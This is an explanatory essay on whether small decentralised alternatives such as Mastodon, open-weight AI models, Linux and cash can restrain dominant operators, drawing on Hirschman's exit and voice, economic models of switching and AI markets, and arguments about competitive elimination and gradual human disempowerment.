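# Decentralised Alternatives as Checks on Concentrated Technological Power

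## What decentralised alternatives are and what they are supposed to do

A few companies and governments run the social networks, payment systems and AI models that much of the world depends on. An *operator* is the company or government that controls such a system and sets its terms. A *decentralised alternative* is a substitute that no single party can alter or switch off for everyone. Examples include a social network spread over many independent servers, an AI model that anyone may download and run, cash, and a clerk who still knows how to fill in forms by hand. Most of these have few users compared with the systems they stand in for, and many will never have more. Advocates think they are still useful because they hold operators in check, provide a fallback when the main system fails, and keep later choices open. Critics expect competition or force to eliminate them.

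### Leaving a large network for a small one

Kelsey Nemec, a neuroscientist at Seattle Children's Hospital, stayed on X, formerly Twitter, because other neuroscientists used it. In The Transmitter's *Huge influx of neuroscientists migrates to Bluesky*, she describes the site as nearly essential because people who weren't on it missed things. After the US election of November 2024, she felt she could leave X without losing much because her colleagues had moved together to Bluesky, a smaller rival.

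In the economist Albert Hirschman's widely used vocabulary, *exit* means leaving a service and *voice* means complaining or organising to change it from within. He argued that each affects how well the other works. Nemec's *outside option*, the best thing she could do if she refused the operator's terms, was poor as long as her colleagues stayed on the service.

Social networks are hard to leave for two reasons. The first is the *network effect*, which makes a service more valuable to each user as more people use it. The second is the *switching cost*, which is what a user loses in money, time, data or contacts by moving. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and campaigner, explains in his newsletter Pluralistic that the main switching cost on a closed service is the people left behind. Together, the network effect and switching costs create a collective action problem, in which everyone in a group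 might prefer to be elsewhere but nobody gains by going first. In the Pluralistic post *If you build it (and it works), Trump will come* (2026), Doctorow writes that people stay on Instagram because "they love their friends more than they hate Mark Zuckerberg".

Suppose Nemec had tried Mastodon instead. Mastodon is a *federated* network of separate servers, each with its own administrator, that exchange posts. Moving from one Mastodon server to another is fairly easy. According to Mastodon's instructions, she would open an account on the new server, link it to the old one and request the move. Her followers would then switch over automatically if their software supports the feature. She would have to export and import the list of people she follows herself. Her old posts would stay behind, and she could not move again for 30 days. If she left X for Mastodon, however, her followers on X would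 not transfer. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (Wang, Koneru and Rajtmajer, 2026) examines academics who tried that move early. Most of them cut back their activity or returned to Twitter, and those with a large Twitter presence were at markedly higher risk of dropping out, as one would expect if an audience is the hardest thing to give up.

She could also have kept both accounts. Using two or more competing services at once is called *multi-homing*, and it is common. Popular Science's *Elon Musk's management is killing Science Twitter* reports a 2023 *Nature* survey of nearly 9,200 researchers, in which almost 7% had quit X and around 46% had taken up other platforms. Even if everyone who quit X had joined another platform, close to two in five respondents were using both X and an alternative. People may use the second account less, though. MediaWell's *Social Media Stampedes*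 reports that only about 21% of journalists who joined Mastodon posted more often there in the first six months, and most remained more active on Twitter.

The need to choose largely disappears if users of different services can reach each other, as users of different email providers can. This is *interoperability*. It usually requires both sides to cooperate, but someone can also build it without the operator's permission, which is called *adversarial* interoperability. Doctorow's example is Facebook in its early days, when most of its future users were on Myspace. Facebook offered them a bot that used their Myspace password to log in several times a day, copy waiting messages into Facebook and send the replies back, so they could leave Myspace without losing touch with people who stayed. Such tools are rare today, which Doctorow blames on laws in many countries that now forbid the reverse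 engineering they depend on.

### Who owns it, who can alter it, where it runs

People call a system decentralised for at least three reasons: no one party owns it, no one party can change it for everybody, or it runs on many machines in many places. A system can meet some of these conditions but not others.

Engineers understand the last of these best. A service that runs on one server stops when that server stops, and the remedy is to add more servers. But a company that owns ten thousand servers can still quickly change the rules on all of them. Nottingham, in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, therefore defines centralisation as a state in which one entity, or a small group, can exclusively observe, capture, control or extract rent from some function of the internet. He treats a gatekeeper as a different kind of problem from a cut cable. He also points out that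 large cloud companies have plenty of spare hardware but rely on one body of code and one control system, and a fault in either can take down the whole service.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum (a blockchain, or shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement), made a similar distinction in a 2017 essay, which the Foundation for Economic Education republished as *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*. "Architectural" decentralisation depends on how many machines make up a system, and "political" decentralisation on how many people or organisations control them. He adds a "logical" kind, tested by asking whether both halves of a system would keep working if it were cut in two, including its users. Mastodon would survive as two smaller networks. The split would be a serious problem for a blockchain, because its purpose is to maintain one record that everybody accepts.

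Buterin's political category covers both who owns a system and who can alter it, and for AI it helps to separate the two. *Open-weight models*, AI models whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run, are difficult to classify.

| System | Who owns it | Who can alter it | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model available only through its maker's service | The maker | The maker, for all users at once | Data centres the maker owns or rents |
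| Open-weight model from one company | The maker, who sets the licence | Anyone, in their own copy | Any sufficiently powerful machine |
| AI agent on a laptop, under permissions its vendor can revise | The user owns the laptop, the vendor the software | The vendor | The laptop |
| Mastodon | Many server owners | Each administrator, on one server | Many servers |

Ownership of an open-weight model is about as centralised as that of any other product, because a single company has usually paid for the training and decided what went into it. Copies of the model run in many places, however, and each holder can retrain their copy to behave differently. Nobody else can alter a copy once it has been downloaded, but only the maker can produce the next version. An open-weight model therefore fits the definition of a decentralised alternative for as long as the existing version is good enough, and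 its users still depend on somebody being willing to publish a successor.

The table includes the laptop agent as a warning that running an agent locally doesn't necessarily remove its vendor's control. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, describes new home computers that can run models of 120 billion parameters, and observes that a vendor still controls an agent on the user's own machine if it can revise the agent's permissions. Cash is hard to classify for the opposite reason. A central bank issues it and can withdraw a banknote from circulation, but nobody can block a particular payment between two people in the same room.

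None of these positions is permanent. *Recentralisation* is the drift of users, hosting or control in a decentralised system towards a few providers, and email is the standard example. Anyone may still run a mail server, but Nottingham describes how the fight against spam made this laborious and pushed people towards large providers. He also notes that a small server has little recourse if a large provider refuses its mail.

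### Voluntary and non-dominant

An alternative is *voluntary* if people use it by choice rather than legal obligation. Voluntary alternatives differ from regulatory measures such as breaking up a company or legally requiring operators to open their services to rivals. Such measures may help alternatives, and some advocates strongly support them, but their effects are evidence about regulation rather than voluntary alternatives.

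*Non-dominant* means that a minority uses the alternative and that it can matter without replacing the main system. Some advocates want more. Doctorow wants to move everyone off the big social networks, and Dash (2026), in *How we'll fight the platform war against Big AI*, wants the largest AI companies to lose. The Ethereum Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, is closer to the non-dominant model. In the mandate it published in March, it ranks resilience above the number of users, counts a billion users in a centralised silo as a failure, and aims to make independence available to those who choose it.

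The modest claim, that a decentralised alternative can matter even with a small market share, is the more interesting one to test but also the easier one to shield from evidence. A 2% share wouldn't refute it, and a determined advocate could say the same of 0.02%. It helps to decide before testing the claim what evidence would count against it.

### Three claims and the observations that bear on them

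The most ambitious claim is that alternatives constrain operators. If users have a tolerable alternative, an operator that raises its prices or degrades its service risks losing them, so it holds back, possibly before anyone leaves. The claim would be supported if an operator improved its terms soon after an alternative became usable, but not in places or products where users had no alternative. Internal documents that mention the alternative would strengthen the case considerably. The claim is weaker if many users leave and the terms stay the same or get worse, or if terms improve just as much where users had no alternative.

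Some results will be hard to interpret. An operator that blocks links to a rival has evidently noticed it, but the block leaves the operator's users worse off. The effects of ordinary competition can also look like those of a decentralised alternative. Dash reports that businesses already switch between AI providers on the fly, which keeps every provider replaceable. When one company cuts its prices because another has, open-weight models may have played no part.

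*Resilience* is the ability to keep a function going, or restore it quickly, when the main system fails. To test the claim that decentralised alternatives provide it, we can measure whether people paid for food, reached their families or received treatment during an outage. The claim is weakened if the alternative was running but hardly anyone had set it up, or if it failed at the same time as the main system. Buterin calls simultaneous failure of this kind common-mode failure, and gives the example of a plane whose four engines all have the same factory fault. A federated network has this weakness if most of its servers rent space from one cloud company. Decentralisation also does not always improve reliability. Nottingham notes that a big operator can afford better upkeep, though its failures reach further, and that dispersed systems may be slower to respond to a problem that affects all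 of them. The Ethereum Foundation sets itself a stricter standard, the "walkaway test", under which Ethereum should continue to work and develop even if the foundation and today's core developers disappeared.

Another claimed benefit is *option value*, the worth of keeping a choice available until more is known. A country that still has cash can decide in ten years how much to rely on electronic payment, whereas one that has scrapped its cash machines would have to rebuild them first. The best evidence would be a choice that people later made and that would have been impossible, or far more expensive, if the alternative had not been maintained. A *fork*, an independent continuation of an open-source project from a copy of its code, can provide such evidence because it lets users carry on when the original owner changes the terms. The evidence counts against the claim if people turn to an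 alternative and find the code unmaintained and the skills gone, or if the upkeep cost more than starting again would have. Option value is the hardest of the claims to test because an alternative may have been worth keeping even if nobody used it, just as insurance may be worth buying for a house that never burns down.

An alternative may serve one purpose but not another. Cash, for example, can keep a shop trading during a network failure without affecting card fees.

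### Two objections

One objection is that decentralised alternatives may not survive competition. If an alternative costs more or does less than its rival, people who keep using it lose ground to those who do not, and it shrinks until nobody can afford to maintain it. If this is right, alternatives should keep losing users, maintainers and money as the gap in cost or quality widens, even among people who say they want them to exist. Long survival beside a far richer rival, especially without subsidy, would be evidence against this objection.

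The other objection is that governments can use coercion. They can ban an alternative, seize its servers, arrest its developers or pressure the app stores that distribute it. This objection is strong if shutdowns last and users have nowhere else to go, and weaker if people keep using the alternative anyway. Even Doctorow, an advocate, expects the US government to retaliate against any foreign service that draws users away from American companies.

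The strength of the two objections depends on a project's size. Competition should hurt the smallest projects most, because they have the fewest people to share the costs, while coercion probably falls more on those that have grown large enough to provoke opposition. If both objections are right, alternatives may be able to survive only within a narrow range of sizes.

### Advocates and doubters

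Buterin argues that systems with many separate controllers are harder to break, attack or corrupt. Doctorow puts his hopes in tools that let people leave a platform and still talk to those who remain. Mike Masnick, who founded the technology site Techdirt, has argued since 2015 for social media built on shared protocols that any company can implement. He announced in Techdirt's *Why I’m Joining The Bluesky Board* (2024) that he was joining the board of Bluesky, which is trying to build this, so he has a stake in whether it succeeds. Anil Dash, a technologist and blogger, wants people to reach AI through open interfaces and to switch freely between models, including free ones that he estimated in June 2026 were about six months behind the best.

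In Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers argues that community-run AI would need funding, common standards and protection from richer competitors, and that communities cannot arrange any of these by voluntary agreement. He also opposes concentrated power, but would rather have professional bodies, insurers and purchasers check the AI companies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that, as AI takes over human roles, those who resist the pressure to hand work to machines will eventually give way to those who do not. If they are right, human-run fallbacks will be among the first things to disappear.

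### The kinds of evidence

Formal models come first because they show when the option to leave could restrain an operator even if nobody uses it, though they cannot show whether those conditions hold. Next is the theoretical argument that competition or force eliminates alternatives. Controlled experiments follow, and can separate the reasons users stay, usually with small stakes and over short periods. Market data cover real operators with real money at risk, but several things change at once. Observations of federated networks show where users and servers end up, but not what the dominant operator would have done without those networks. Outage records test backups directly in the few places where something has broken. Case reports of operators giving way, and of governments shutting things down, come last. They are the best source on motives and the order of events, but a poor guide to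 frequency because few people report cases where nothing happened.

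## Models in which an alternative constrains an operator

An operator can worsen its terms by raising prices, showing more advertisements, collecting more data or filling a feed with posts nobody asked for. To compare these, suppose we express each as the amount a user would pay per month to avoid it, and call the total *x*. She stays until leaving becomes the better choice, so the most she will tolerate is:

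*x* = quality gap + network gap + switching cost

The quality gap is how much better the operator's service works than the best alternative, ignoring who else uses either one. The network gap is the value to a user of reaching people who use the operator's service but not the alternative. The switching cost here covers only the money, time and data she loses by moving, because the network gap already accounts for her contacts. This cost is spread over the months she expects to benefit.

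If a user values the operator's better product at $2 and its larger network at $6, and moving to the alternative would cost her $3, the operator can worsen its terms by up to $11 before she leaves. If the two services interoperate fully, the network gap disappears and the limit falls to $5. If moving also costs nothing, the limit is $2, the value of the operator's better product. Improving the alternative also lowers the limit, but it may not be enough by itself. Without interoperability, even if the alternative were $2 better than the operator's service, she would stay on the worse service until its terms worsened by more than $7.

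If every user is like her, the operator sets its terms just inside the limit and nobody leaves. An alternative with no users can therefore constrain an operator, provided that people know about it and could use it. The network gap of $6 assumes that she leaves alone. If her colleagues go with her, as Nemec's did when they left X for Bluesky, the gap may be much smaller, so her decision to leave depends a lot on what she expects them to do.

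In practice an operator has to guess where the limit lies. If it guesses too high, people may leave, and the difficulty of switching back discourages them from returning.

### When only a minority is ready to leave

Users differ in how much worsening they will tolerate. Suppose some would leave if the terms worsened by more than $3, perhaps because most of their friends already use the alternative, and the rest only if they worsened by more than $11. Suppose too that the operator must offer everyone the same terms, and gains a dollar from each remaining user for each dollar's worth of worsening. If it stops at $3, it keeps everybody and gains $3 per user. If it goes to $11, it loses the first group and gains $11 from each of the others. If the first group is a share *m* of users, the operator prefers the harsher terms as long as 11(1 − *m*) is greater than 3, which holds until *m* reaches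 8/11, or about 73%. Even if 70% of users would leave, the remaining 30% would bring in $3.30 for every original user.

This seriously weakens the claim that a small alternative protects everyone. If only 5% of users are ready to leave, the alternative does not protect the other 95%. The threshold is lower when the operator already profits from users before worsening its terms. If it already earns $10 from each user, it makes $13 per user by keeping everyone, or $21 from each user who stays under the harsher terms. The threshold is then 8/21, or about 38% of users, which is still a large share.

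Departures may also make the service less valuable to those who stay. Suppose the network gap shrinks steadily as people move to the alternative, from $6 when everyone is with the operator to nothing when the two services are the same size. If 30% leave, the limit for those who stay drops from $11 to $7.40. Without the extra $10 of ordinary revenue, the threshold falls from 73% to about 46%. It would fall further if the first to leave were the people whose posts others came to read.

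An operator that can tell who is likely to leave can get around this constraint by charging those people $3 and keeping everyone else at $11. Nobody leaves, so the network gap never shrinks. Phone companies do something similar when they offer a discount to customers who ring to cancel. The alternative then helps only the people prepared to use it. Its effect may also not show in published prices, which makes market evidence harder to interpret.

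### Who leaves and who complains

In these calculations a departure matters only because it costs the operator money. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman was more interested in how the managers of a declining firm learn of the decline and reverse it. He thought a firm was best off with a mixture of alert and inert customers, because the alert ones would warn its managers by leaving and the inert ones would keep it in business while it recovered.

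Hirschman argued that a little competition may suit a "lazy" monopolist, one that is content to be mediocre, because it takes away the most troublesome customers. One of his main examples was the Nigerian railways, which kept performing badly even though lorries competed with them for long-distance freight. The shippers who cared most about good service, and would have complained most, had moved to lorries. Losing customers did not trouble the managers much, because the government covered the railways' losses.

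The users who would leave at $3 may be the same people whose complaints would have improved the terms for everyone else. If a social network's most persistent critics move to Mastodon, its managers lose some revenue but also face fewer complaints. Whether this leaves the remaining users worse off depends on how much the managers care about the lost revenue. Managers who answer to shareholders should care more than those running a subsidised railway, though perhaps not much more if only a few per cent of users leave.

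Exit also carries less information than a complaint. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, a later discussion of Hirschman's ideas, points out that a firm may not learn why a customer left. Someone who closes an account might be objecting to the price, the moderation or the owner's politics.

An alternative can also strengthen voice, because an operator that ignores a complaint may lose the user who made it. Hirschman recognised this, and argued that loyalty helps by keeping people in place long enough to complain while leaving them free to go. But people may also complain more where they have few alternatives. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, modelled voice as an informal bargain in which customers complain and the firm responds to keep their future business. They found such bargains more likely in concentrated markets, and tested the model on tweets to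 major US airlines, which became more frequent when quality fell. A large number of complaints about an operator is therefore weak evidence that its users have an alternative.

In a later article with the same title as his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman wrote that he had generally treated speaking up as a burden and leaving as none, and that this had led him to underrate voice. On social networks, leaving is often the greater burden. A user can post a complaint in a minute but may lose her whole audience if she leaves.

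### Rivals that have not arrived yet

A competitor that does not exist yet may still constrain an operator. In *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure* (1982), the economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig showed that the possibility of entry can force a monopolist to charge no more than its costs. Suppose it costs $10 to serve a customer and the monopolist charges $15. A newcomer with the same costs could charge $14, take all the customers, make $4 on each and leave when the monopolist responded. To prevent this "hit-and-run" entry, the monopolist has to charge $10 from the start, so the price is competitive even though nobody enters and the market has only one seller.

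The result requires customers to switch immediately, the newcomer to recover everything it spent on setting up, and the monopolist to be slow in changing its price. Critics attacked the last assumption in particular. A company can cut its price in an afternoon, while a competitor may need a year to build a product. A sensible newcomer therefore considers the price it will face after it enters. If it expects the monopolist to drop to $10 that day, it stays away because it would never recover its set-up costs, and the monopolist goes on charging $15.

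Decentralised alternatives avoid part of this objection because many already exist. An open-weight model that people have downloaded does not have to enter the market, and a price cut will not remove it from their machines. The assumption that customers switch immediately is still a problem, since users of a social network may wait for their friends to switch first.

### A free rival that never catches up

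*Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006) models competition between Linux, an operating system that anyone may copy and modify, and Microsoft's Windows. A mixed duopoly is a market with two suppliers that have different objectives. In this model, Microsoft maximises profit, while Linux is free of charge and does not need to make a profit.

In each period a new group of buyers arrives, and each buyer either pays for Windows or takes Linux. Each system becomes more valuable as its own user base grows, because users report faults and outside developers write programs for it, and less valuable as the other's user base grows. The effect of past users fades at a rate δ. Windows starts ahead, but Linux improves more with each user.

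A buyer who can get Linux for free will pay no more for Windows than the difference in value between the two. This is like the leaving condition with the quality and network gaps combined and no switching cost. Without Linux, Microsoft could charge for the full value of Windows, so Linux lowers both Microsoft's prices and its long-run profit.

The two systems coexist if Microsoft could stay ahead by giving Windows away. At a price of zero, every new buyer would choose Windows, and its user base would level off at 1/δ groups of buyers, where δ is the share of past users who stop counting in each period. If δ is a tenth, the user base levels off at 10 groups. Microsoft can then remain in the market alongside Linux if Windows needs a lead equivalent to 6 groups to be as valuable as Linux, but it must eventually leave, whatever it charges, if Windows needs a lead of 12.

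When the condition for coexistence holds, Windows keeps its lead no matter how much faster Linux learns. Microsoft protects that lead by charging less than it could in the short run, which keeps its user base large. If it considered only present profit, Linux would overtake it. Linux therefore never catches up, but it still holds down the price of Windows, which is very close to what advocates of non-dominant alternatives hope for.

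The benefit to society as a whole is less certain. Linux draws some outside developers away from Windows, which makes Windows less useful. If this effect is large, buyers and Microsoft together may be better off with Windows alone, despite the higher price. The model also assumes that Linux will be maintained, so it cannot show whether a free alternative would run out of maintainers.

Piracy helps Windows in this model. People who copy Windows illegally enlarge its user base without paying, and some of them would otherwise have used Linux. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat compared shipments of server operating systems in 45 countries in 2001 and found that Linux did worse relative to Windows where piracy was more common. The association is weak, with a p-value of about 0.09, and other differences between countries could explain it.

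### When the operator chooses how hard it is to leave

The leaving condition treats the switching cost as a fixed number, but operators can influence it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; model revised November 2026) analyses an AI developer that decides how much to charge and how open to be. Its customer is a *deployer*, a company that builds a product on someone else's model, as the software company Notion does with Anthropic's Claude. Openness ranges from good documentation to downloadable weights.

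The model has two periods. In the first, the developer sets its fee and its openness, and the deployer decides how much effort to put into adapting the developer's model. In the second, a competing developer arrives and the deployer may switch. Openness makes the first developer's model easier to adapt, but some of what that developer publishes also helps the deployer adapt the competitor's. Experience, by contrast, discourages switching, because the more the deployer has used the first model, the better it knows that model's quirks and the easier it is to keep using it.

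The developer's best strategy depends on how much the deployer learns from use:

| Learning from use | Fee | Openness | Does the deployer stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak ("Harvest") | High | Full | No |
| Stronger ("Defend") | High | Restricted | Yes |
| Strongest ("Dominate") | Low | Partial, but greater than under "Defend" | Yes |

The developer charges a low fee only when it expects early use to help it keep the deployer. If the deployer is going to leave anyway, the developer charges what it can in the meantime. Easier exit therefore does not always improve the terms, contrary to the simple leaving condition.

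It also produces what Xu and colleagues call the "openness trap". If the government requires full openness while the developer is charging a low fee, the competitor's model becomes so easy to adopt that the developer can no longer keep the deployer. The developer therefore raises its fee to earn what it can before the deployer leaves. The deployer may then do less with the model in the first period than it did before the rule. The trap occurs when this loss exceeds the later gain from easier adaptation of the competitor's model. Outside these conditions, the requirement does no harm and may help. The trap can disappear if the deployer can transfer its experience to another model, because the developer then finds it harder to keep the deployer even without the rule.

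The trap concerns a legal requirement, and the alternative in the model is another company's product. But the same reasoning would presumably apply to a voluntary tool that made switching very easy. If an operator thought its users were certain to leave, it might treat them worse until they did.

### Lower fees without more safety

The leaving condition also combines every kind of worsening into a single number, as if an alternative that lowered the price would improve everything else. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) treats price and safety separately. In its model, one AI provider supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to serve customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency, not the provider, pays for the damage.

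The provider first decides how much to spend on making its model safer. It then bargains with each firm over the fee, and each firm decides how much safety training to add. The provider has a reason to spend because a safer model is worth more to the firms, and the provider receives part of that value through the fee.

If the firms have a better outside option, such as another provider, a company that might enter the market, or an open-weight model, they can bargain harder and the fee falls, but the provider's safety spending does not change. A simplified example with one firm shows why. The provider receives half of whatever the model is worth to the firm beyond its outside option, and pays for safety itself.

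| Provider's safety spending | Value of the model to the firm | Provider's profit if the outside option is worth 0 | Provider's profit if the outside option is worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 14 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 15 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

The better outside option reduces the provider's profit by 4 in every row, so a spending level of 1 is still the most profitable choice. The firm gets a much better deal, but the model is exactly as safe as before. This result can fail if the outside option is too good. If it were worth 13, the provider could not make a profit at any level of safety spending in the table and would have no reason to serve the firm.

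The result is different if firms use the open-weight model instead of only mentioning it in bargaining. A provider's safety work benefits all its customers, whereas Tsoy assumes that each firm using the open-weight model has to do its own. Total safety investment is then generally lower. It is the same only if the firms were already adding enough training of their own to make up for whatever the provider left undone.

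Tsoy assumes that the firms are alike and that none can use access to AI to drive the others out of business. He also considers only failures short of catastrophe, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice. Even so, his model is a good reason not to treat falling AI prices as a sign that competition is making AI safer.

### Dependence on a kind operator

A hypothetical operator could worsen its terms by $11 but chooses to stop at $1. Another can worsen its terms by at most $5, and does. The first operator's users are better off but, according to one tradition of political philosophy, less free.

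Modern adherents of republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the American party, define freedom as *non-domination*, meaning that nobody has arbitrary power over you. *Exit Left* (Taylor, 2017) quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, in which one person dominates another by having "the capacity to interfere with impunity and at will" in some of the other's choices. A kind operator has this capacity even if it never uses it, so its users depend on its goodwill, and a new owner might be less kind.

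Pettit's main remedy is voice. In his view, power is not arbitrary if its holders have to follow the declared interests of the people it affects. He gives the example of a drinker who hands over the key to his drinks cupboard and asks the keeper not to return it without a day's notice. A keeper who refuses to give it back at once is following the drinker's instructions and does not dominate him. Taylor supposes that many people offer to look after keys and the drinker can choose among them. The drinker could then leave any keeper who was careless or unreliable, and would hardly need to give instructions at all.

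Taylor takes the idea from Adam Smith, who observed that a tradesman with hundreds of customers does not depend absolutely on any one of them. Taylor had already argued in *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013) that republicans should celebrate competitive markets instead of just accepting them. He also wants people to have the information and money they need to leave, since a right to leave is of little use to those who can't afford to.

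On this view, an alternative can be valuable even if the operator's terms never change, because it limits what the operator could do. The argument is therefore hard to test with data on prices or quality. An alternative can also protect most users less than it appears to. If a minority can leave at $3 and the operator can offer better terms only to them, everyone else is still exposed to a worsening of $11.

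Critics can reply that exit without voice is not enough. If all five services a user can choose from collect the same data, moving won't help, and she needs some way to change the rules. People who cannot leave need voice even more, and Hirschman's argument suggests that they may lose their best advocates when others go. Taylor's partial answer is that people speak more freely when they are able to leave. This seems right for an employee with a bad boss, because her departure would be noticed. It is less convincing for one user among hundreds of millions, who probably needs other people to complain or leave with her.

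### Power inside the alternative

Users who leave an operator for a decentralised service may also come to depend on someone new. On Mastodon this is the server's administrator, and on a blockchain it is the *miners*, who collect users' transactions into blocks and add them to the shared ledger. *Analyzing the Economic Impact of Decentralization on Users* (Levy, Weinberg and Zhou, 2025) examines when competition among miners keeps transaction prices down.

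In the model, nobody owns the ledger, and fixed rules release a set amount of space on it. Miners spend money on computing power or some other resource, and each receives space in proportion to its share of the total spending. They sell the space to users, and each can set a minimum price. A miner that holds out for a higher price sells less space but earns more on what it sells. This is worthwhile only for a miner with a large share, so whether all the space can sell at the ordinary market price depends on the largest miner's share.

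Suppose demand for block space falls steadily from one unit at a price of zero to nothing at a price of 1, and the rules release three-quarters of a unit. Selling all of it requires a price of 0.25. A single miner would earn more by selling only half a unit at 0.50. With two equal miners, each would still gain by raising its price to about 0.31 and leaving a sixth of its space unsold. With three equal miners, none gains by holding back, and the price can stay at 0.25. If one miner held half the space, it would gain by raising its price even if hundreds of tiny miners held the rest.

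These results apply only to patient users, who do not mind which block their transaction goes into. The one miner who produces the next block can charge a monopoly price to anyone who needs to be in it. Even for patient users, the model does not always have a stable outcome in which each miner sticks to one level of spending and one price.

Levy and colleagues do not compare decentralised ledgers with centralised ones, so their model cannot show that users are better off on a blockchain than with an ordinary payment company. They describe an earlier model that compares Bitcoin with a monopolist. The monopolist immediately serves only the users who will pay most, whereas Bitcoin serves everyone but makes them wait. Levy and colleagues also assume that the miners always remain separate businesses. If the miners merged or agreed on prices, they could charge as much as a monopolist, even though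 the ledger would still have no owner.

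## Arguments that competition or force eliminates alternatives

In Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat's model, Linux holds down the price of Windows indefinitely, but only because the model assumes somebody will always maintain Linux. Several writers doubt that alternatives last that long. Some expect more competitive rivals to wear them down, and others point out that an alternative that cannot defend itself exists only while stronger parties allow it to.

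### The parable of the tribes

The American writer Andrew Schmookler makes the broadest version of the competitive argument in *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984). He imagines several tribes living within reach of one another. They live in peace if they all choose it, but if one sets out to conquer, each of the others faces one of four outcomes. The last column of the table below extends his idea to companies.

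| Outcome | What happens to the tribe | A commercial counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | The aggressor kills its people and takes its land | A small service goes bankrupt in a price war |
| Transformation | The aggressor conquers it and remakes it to suit the conqueror | The operator buys the service and folds it into its own |
| Withdrawal | It flees to remote land that nobody else wants yet | The service retreats to a few hobbyists |
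| Imitation | It defends itself by adopting the aggressor's methods | The service takes on investors and advertising |

Schmookler argues that a single tribe can force a contest for power on all the others, and none of them can end it. Whatever they do, the aggressor's methods spread. Japan, one of his examples of imitation, industrialised to avoid being taken over by Western empires. It stayed independent but had to give up much of its old way of life.

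Schmookler's parable fits rivalry between states better than competition between companies. He defines power as the capacity to achieve one's will against the will of another, and his tribes have no authority above them. Companies are subject to courts, and a large company can't seize a small one's servers just because it is larger. Customers who leave a small service for a big one usually do so because they prefer it. The parable applies to companies only where competition leaves them about as little choice as an invasion would.

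Schmookler allows that the weak may survive for centuries, because harsh conquerors provoke resistance and people hold on to their culture even under foreign rule. The Romans, for example, found it easier to tolerate local customs. But he calls selection "irresistible" over the long run, which makes the theory hard to test, because a supporter can say that any surviving alternative will be eliminated eventually. He also concedes that the rise of more powerful societies doesn't prove that selection for power caused it, since many of the same changes helped people in other ways.

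The theory depends on nobody restraining the aggressor. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and still exists, partly because treaties and larger countries discourage anyone from invading it. That fits the remedy Schmookler (2017) proposed much later in *Better Human Story # 5*, which is to reduce and eventually end the anarchy between societies.

### Competition without conquest

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how people could lose out without anyone attacking them. He imagines minds that run on computers and can copy themselves as fast as they can pay for hardware. Unless something intervenes, the minds that spend all their income on work and making more copies eventually make up almost the whole population, outnumbering those that spend some of it on things they enjoy for their own sake, such as art or play. In another version, people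 hand over one mental function after another to standard software modules, until the economy is extremely productive and perhaps nobody in it is conscious.

Bostrom's argument requires enjoyment to be a net disadvantage. If play made the minds more inventive, those who played might grow faster. His solution is also awkward for advocates of decentralisation, because it relies on a central authority to protect the less competitive way of life. He suggests a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, which could tax the hard workers or otherwise change the rules in favour of everyone else. The singleton could be a democracy or a dictatorship.

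Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about AI that does not depend on minds copying themselves. They argue that people now influence the economy, government and culture explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy. People also have implicit influence, because institutions need them to work, pay taxes and take part, and so have to keep them reasonably content. As AI takes over this work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and votes and purchases may come to matter less too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on their paper, argues in evolutionary terms that cultures have so far had to keep humans economically productive, and therefore alive, but will not have to once machines do the work.

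A firm that keeps its human staff while its competitors switch to cheaper AI has to raise its prices or accept lower profits, and in time it may have to switch as well or close. A country that restricts AI may collect less tax and field a weaker army than a neighbour that does not. Civil liberties could come under the same pressure. The introduction to Robert Wiblin's August 2025 interview with David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, describes governments facing millions of unemployed citizens who have become full-time activists. Governments that try to preserve people's rights may be at a disadvantage against those that restrict them.

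The case of the firm depends on customers caring mainly about price and quality. Some will pay extra for a human teacher or nurse, and a firm that serves them can survive with higher costs. Nobody can say yet how many such customers there are, or whether they will still have the money once AI has taken their own jobs.

People can depend on AI without losing control permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and never again having a realistic way to regain it. An alternative that 1% of people use cannot stop the rest from becoming dependent, but it may preserve a realistic way to regain influence, which would keep any disempowerment from being permanent.

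### How fast a share falls

If an alternative always grows more slowly than the main system, simple arithmetic gives its future share. Let *s* be its starting share, *g* the gap between the two growth rates and *t* the number of years. With continuous compounding, the ratio of the alternative's size to the main system's size after *t* years is:

ratio = *s*/(1 − *s*) × e^(−*gt*)

An alternative with a 10% share starts with a ratio of 1 to 9. If it grows 2 percentage points a year more slowly than the rest, its share falls to 3.9% after 50 years (a ratio of 1/9 × e^(−1), or about 0.041). If the gap is 30 points, its share falls to 0.55% after only 10 years (a ratio of 1/9 × e^(−3), or about 0.0055).

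Growth gaps of 2 percentage points between national economies are common. A 30-point gap that lasts a decade is more like the rise of a new internet service, or what might happen if AI-run firms grew far faster than human-run ones.

The share does not reveal whether the alternative itself is growing, because only the gap appears in the formula.

| Main system's growth per year | Alternative's growth per year | Years | Alternative's final share | Alternative's final size (start = 100) |
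|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 50 | 3.9% | 448 |
| 1% | −1% | 50 | 3.9% | 61 |
| 50% | 20% | 10 | 0.55% | 739 |
| 20% | −10% | 10 | 0.55% | 37 |

An alternative that ends up with 0.55% of the total may have grown to seven times its starting size or shrunk by nearly two-thirds. It never reaches zero in the formula, but it disappears when it becomes too small to pay for its upkeep.

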